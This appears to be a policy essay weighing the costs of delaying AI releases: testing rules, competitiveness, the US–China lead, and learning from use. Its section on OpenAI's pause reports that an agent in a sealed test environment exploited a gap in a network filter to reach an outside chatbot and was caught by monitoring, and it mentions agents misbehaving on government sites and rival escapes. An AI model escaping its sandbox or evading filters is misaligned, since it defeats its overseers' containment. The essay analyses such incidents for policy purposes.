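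Reputation restrains AI developers best when people can tell whose model caused the damage. A bank will notice if its own system fails, but a hospital may never learn which model a criminal used to write the malware that hit it. Knight Capital had strong commercial reasons to check its eight servers but didn't, so even the risk of a large private loss doesn't guarantee careful testing.

Compulsory testing is a stronger alternative to a timing rule. If no developer could release a model until an outside body had passed it, developers could not skip the tests, and a common release date would add little. A timing rule is more useful where testers can be rushed or nobody can block a release. American arrangements currently leave that gap. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to close it by letting the government block or deter dangerous deployments, with fines based on a company's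 worldwide revenue.

Ferguson complained that such rules protect the companies asking for them. A $10 million testing bill is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could put a small one out of business. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by exempting newcomers until they become quite large. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

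The complaint applies more strongly to timing rules than to testing rules. Suppose a start-up finishes its first good model on July 2 and the next release window is in January. An established developer could sell its older models during those six months, but the start-up would have to pay salaries with nothing to sell. Exempting small developers would solve this, but it would also let a small developer release a dangerous model at any time. The independent directors of a FINRA-style body, or the agency supervising it, should decide when a new competitor can enter the market. If the largest developers sat on the board and voted on that decision, Ferguson's suspicion would be hard to answer.

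## What delay costs in competitiveness

Making developers wait causes losses even if they spend the whole wait testing. Users go without the better model, customers may leave for developers the rule doesn't cover, a country may lose part of its lead over others, and it takes longer for everyone to learn how the model behaves in real use. These losses fall on different people, and some are much easier to limit than others, though people arguing about slowing AI often treat them as one.

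### Putting the losses in one sum

Suppose an American rule delays every new model by two months. A hospital that wanted the newest model keeps using the previous one, so it only goes without the improvements for those two months. The developer loses some customers to foreign rivals, but none to American ones, which have to wait as well.

How much the developer loses depends mostly on whether the customers who leave during the delay come back. If it earns $500 million a month and 5% of its business leaves during the delay, it loses $50 million. If half of that business stays away for another year, it loses a further $150 million. Losing customers is a real risk, since Mills reports that the leading developers already have to keep them from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. The country, though, loses little when a customer moves from one American developer to another.

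Let *H* be the harm that a delay averts, *B* the benefit that users forgo each month, *m* the number of months, and *L* the expected loss to rivals outside the rule. The delay pays if

*H* > *B* × *m* + *L*.

This is the earlier inequality, but it splits society's loss from waiting into two parts and leaves out any saving on wasteful racing. Knowledge from real use affects *H* rather than having its own term, because testers who can't watch people use a model will find fewer of its faults.

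Some invented values show how the test works. Suppose two months of testing cut the chance of a $30 billion accident by two percentage points, which avoids $600 million in expected harm. Users forgo $200 million a month in benefits, or $400 million in all. A 10% chance that outside rivals make lasting gains worth $1 billion adds an expected cost of $100 million. The delay therefore costs $500 million, for a net benefit of $100 million.

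The next table shows the new result, in millions of dollars, when one value changes and the others stay fixed. The ranges are wider for values that are harder to estimate.

| Value changed | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of an accident (2 points) | 0.4 points | −380 | 10 points | +2,500 |
| Cost of an accident ($30 billion) | $10 billion | −300 | $90 billion | +1,300 |
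| Monthly benefit to users ($200 million) | $100 million | +300 | $400 million | −300 |
| Chance of lasting gains by outside rivals (10%) | 2% | +180 | 50% | −300 |

Any of the four quantities can reverse the answer, but the reduction in the chance of an accident matters most and is the hardest to estimate. A developer can roughly estimate *B* from what customers pay, but nobody has a record of the catastrophes that a given month of testing prevented.

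A delay can pass this test and still be too long. Testers usually find the most common faults first, so the first month might avert $400 million of harm and the second only $200 million. If each month costs $250 million, a two-month delay would yield a net benefit of $100 million, but a one-month delay would yield $150 million.

The result changes if *L* includes a country's military and political position. If losing the lead would cost $100 billion, even a 1% chance of losing it has an expected cost of $1 billion, and the delay in the example is no longer worthwhile. Anyone who chooses a figure that large because AI will be so powerful should probably also raise the $30 billion assumed for an accident, since a more powerful model can do more damage.

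### How far behind is three months?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress by the length of task that models can complete. They time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length now doubles about every 3.6 months. A firm that has to use models three months behind the newest therefore has a reach that is shorter by a factor of

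2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8.

The best public models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so the models of a firm three months behind would manage tasks of about 15 hours. This ratio of 1.8 stays the same as long as the lag is three months and the trend holds, but the gap in hours keeps growing, from 12 now to about 24 when both figures have doubled.

Being able to handle tasks 1.8 times as long need not make a firm 1.8 times as productive. Suppose 90% of its working hours go on tasks shorter than 15 hours, 6% on tasks of 15 to 27 hours and 4% on longer ones. The older model can already attempt nearly everything the firm does. The newer one will usefully fail less often on the short tasks and handle some of the long ones, but the delay is unlikely to reduce the firm's output by anything close to 44%. Staff can also split a 25-hour job into two parts for the older model and check the work in between.

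The measure also gives little information about work without a clear right answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A firm that mainly needs judgement probably loses less from a three-month wait than one that writes software.

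*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more generally that no scale of AI capability has steps that always mean the same amount of improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Doubling the length of task a model can complete does not mean doubling its ability. A delay can therefore also reduce competitiveness more than it appears to. If a bank's network repairs take 20 hours each, a model that can complete 27-hour tasks may be able to do them, while one that can complete only 15-hour tasks mostly fails.

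### Exchanges that slowed down alone

Speed bumps offer some evidence on whether customers leave a firm that slows down when its rivals don't. IEX has had a 350-microsecond delay since it became a stock exchange, and has mostly handled between 2% and 4% of American share trading. NYSE American, a small exchange with the same owner as the New York Stock Exchange, copied the delay in 2017 and removed it in 2019. Its share of trading stayed below 1% while the delay was in place.

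The two exchanges had the same delay but different market shares, so the delay alone can't explain the difference. IEX had built its reputation on protecting investors and also repriced their orders when it predicted a price change, whereas NYSE American was already a minor exchange before it added the delay. We can't tell from either case what would have happened without the delay, but both show that an exchange can survive with one, and it didn't bring much business to either.

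Eurex later extended its speed bump to all its share and index options, which it probably would not have done if traders were leaving. But traders who want options on German shares have few other places to trade them. Similarly, an AI developer would probably lose few customers by waiting two months if nobody else could match its model, but it could lose many if three competitors had similar ones.

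### Late arrivals in Europe

Some AI models have reached the EU late or not at all, according to GovAI's comparison of American releases. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and UK in March 2023 and to those in the EU that July. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its first release in September 2023.

Google remained one of the leading developers despite launching Bard nearly four months late in the EU, a very large market. That doesn't show how many European customers it lost. ChatGPT was already available in most of the EU, and some people who got used to it that spring may never have tried Bard. Measuring the loss would require comparing Google's share in the EU with its share in similar countries where it launched on time.

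These delays are also poor evidence about the benefits of waiting, because they came largely from disputes over privacy and competition law. The time went more to legal work than to safety testing.

Italy provides a sharper test of what users give up, because a privacy dispute made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people also began using tools that bypass blocks. Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

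So the loss was brief, uneven and partly avoidable, at least with the models of 2023. The same ban would very likely hurt more today, because AI now does far more of a programmer's work. But a waiting period would only hold back the next model, while the Italian dispute took away models that people already used.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI, a leading developer, chose to stop training in September 2026. It was the company's second halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a sealed test environment found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a reviewer received it three minutes later. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents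 had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer.

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. ChatGPT and the service that businesses connect to kept running throughout, but users lost the benefits of a new model on September 28, when the company held back the finished GPT-6.1 Astra. Although the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Users lost less than it might appear, because this model couldn't have given customers an agent that stays within its instructions.

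OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitiveness, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). As a rough estimate based on the doubling time, if 11 days of pause set back every later model by 11 days, each would have about 7% less reach than it would otherwise have had on the same date. Including an earlier two-week halt to some of its training would bring that to about 15%. The real loss could be larger, because OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more work on alignment, or smaller, if researchers used the time for other things.

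Monitoring is a more lasting expense. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system OpenAI introduced after the first halt adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI won't charge customers for it. If the system covered all research, and research speed depended on computing power as in Tadepalli's formula, OpenAI's research would be about 8% slower while the monitoring continued. Over a year, OpenAI would lose about a month of progress, more than it lost from both halts together.

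OpenAI's pause is a weak test of what a developer loses by stopping alone, because Anthropic, its main rival, also cut back some work. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't need to slow down. By late September, after escapes of its own, it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, 北京商报 reports.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a steadier pace may not slow a developer down at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a developer that avoided them might finish just as early. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company's problems over one summer, and a slower developer would have accidents too. The argument is strongest for delays that developers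 use to fix their test environments, since a slower schedule alone wouldn't have closed the gap in the filter.

### Would delay hand the lead to China?

President Trump refused to slow American developers even after OpenAI's disclosures because, he said, "we're leading China by a lot". In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a three-month delay imposed only on American developers would use up between a third and a half of that lead.

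In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has protected its advantage in computing power, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has failed to close loopholes in its export controls, and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic thinks cooperation with China on safety is also more likely in the first scenario. The company competes with those Chinese developers, so it gains from tighter controls whether or not they are good policy. Still, its chief executive has also asked for a legal waiting period on AI research, so he evidently thinks the country can protect its lead and slow down at the same time.

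How much a delay reduces competitiveness depends partly on the kind of delay. A fixed three-month wait pushes back every release by three months, so the United States loses three months of its lead once, however many models follow. The loss is somewhat larger if the wait also applies to using models for AI research, because each model helps to build the next. A cap on computing power slows the rate of progress. If a cap halved the American rate while China's stayed the same, the United States would lose six months of lead every year.

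Parrack replies that the real American advantage is in computing power, where he estimates that the US leads China by about nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he estimates that the American lab works 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with under a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

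The American advantage in computing power also carries over to running AI. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power, China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's remaining half. If three American labs each spent half a unit on research, the ratio would still be 15. With Wang's lower estimate of the American advantage, seven to one, the first ratio would be 13.

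Computing power makes up for some delays better than others. Parrack defends slowing research while developers keep deploying their existing models. A release window or a wait before public use delays deployment itself, and more chips can't shorten a 60-day wait. The United States could still run far more copies of AI than China, but they would be copies of an older model.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that national chip totals are the wrong measure, because China would need only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans. If three Chinese labs, each with 1 unit to an American lab's 3.5, pooled their chips, the American advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. On Parrack's estimate of how chips affect research, the American lab would then be only 8% faster. Antitrust law would make it hard for American labs to pool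 their own chips in response. CSIS adds, however, that training a frontier model by 2030 may take millions of chips, in which case pooling would no longer be enough. Parrack also considers pooling, along with the possibility that export controls fail.

Chinese labs may also do more with each chip. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told Congress in testimony published by Brookings that Chinese developers had turned to better algorithms and engineering because they lacked computing power. That seems right, and it helps explain why the American lead in Parrack's figures is only six to nine months. If American labs had been working 1.9 times as fast for long, their lead should be larger by now. Either the speed advantage is recent or smaller than he thinks, or Chinese developers are catching up through efficiency or copying.

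In the other main reply, Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, argue that slower American progress would slow China as well. Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American ones, so they would have less capable models to learn from. There would also be less worth stealing. *America First* makes the same argument about open models from the rest of the world.

A simple formula shows what this is worth. Let *s* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying American work. A delay of *m* months then shortens the American lead by about

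*m* × (1 − *s*).

If *s* is a third, a three-month delay costs two months of lead. If *s* is zero, it costs all three.

Nobody has a good estimate of *s*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* casts doubt on the idea that most Chinese advances come from theft or imitation, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. It also says that most labs train on each other's models, including American labs on American ones. These figures make a value of *s* near one hard to believe, but it could still be one third, because excellent researchers can also save a few months by copying.

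The copying argument also depends on what the rule delays. Holding back public release denies rivals the model outputs they would train on, but a thief can still steal a model that only staff use. Parrack therefore wants developers to spend the time on security, without which China could take much of the lead overnight. *America First* adds that developers can release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress much. If so, delaying public release reduces the research lead only a little, and less than delaying research would, though it is worse for customers.

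A single three-month delay to public release seems tolerable for the United States if its lead over China really is six months or more. A year's delay would be risky, and would be justified only if it prevented very large harms or if China agreed to wait as well.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists disagree about whether people learn much by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that makes every industry that adopts it grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some industries can't go back to the old technology. As time passes without one, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best plan is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it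 more slowly, because there is more to lose.

In that model, people learn as time passes, whether or not many industries have adopted the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that this assumption matters a great deal. If regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in use, delay postpones the discovery, so faster adoption is often better. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can stop using the technology after something goes wrong.

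Developers' experience supports Gans on how people learn. Anthropic and OpenAI both missed serious faults until their staff used the models for ordinary work. Fazl Barez of Oxford University says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's adds that tests of single agents may not predict how a group will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome. Developers could run large groups of agents in a laboratory, though, so learning how groups behave depends more on having many agents than on releasing them to the public.

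A developer can learn nearly as much from a small release as from a large one. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000 each month. Fifty staff testers together have a 0.5% chance of seeing it in a month. With 20,000 early users, the chance is about 86%, and on average two of them will be affected. With a million users, the developer will almost certainly find the fault, but it will affect about 100 people. If the fault deletes a file, the release to 20,000 is clearly the best choice, and keeping the model in the laboratory for another month would be nearly useless.

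If the fault helps somebody spread a disease, even two cases are unacceptable, so the developer should wait and look for the fault in other ways, though they may be slower. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice suits this kind of harm, while Gans's suits harm that people can undo. A single model may cause both kinds, so its developer could let 20,000 people use it for office work while blocking questions about biology until the slower tests are complete.

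Learning from early users is riskier with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it after finding a fault. This makes a month of testing before release much more valuable.
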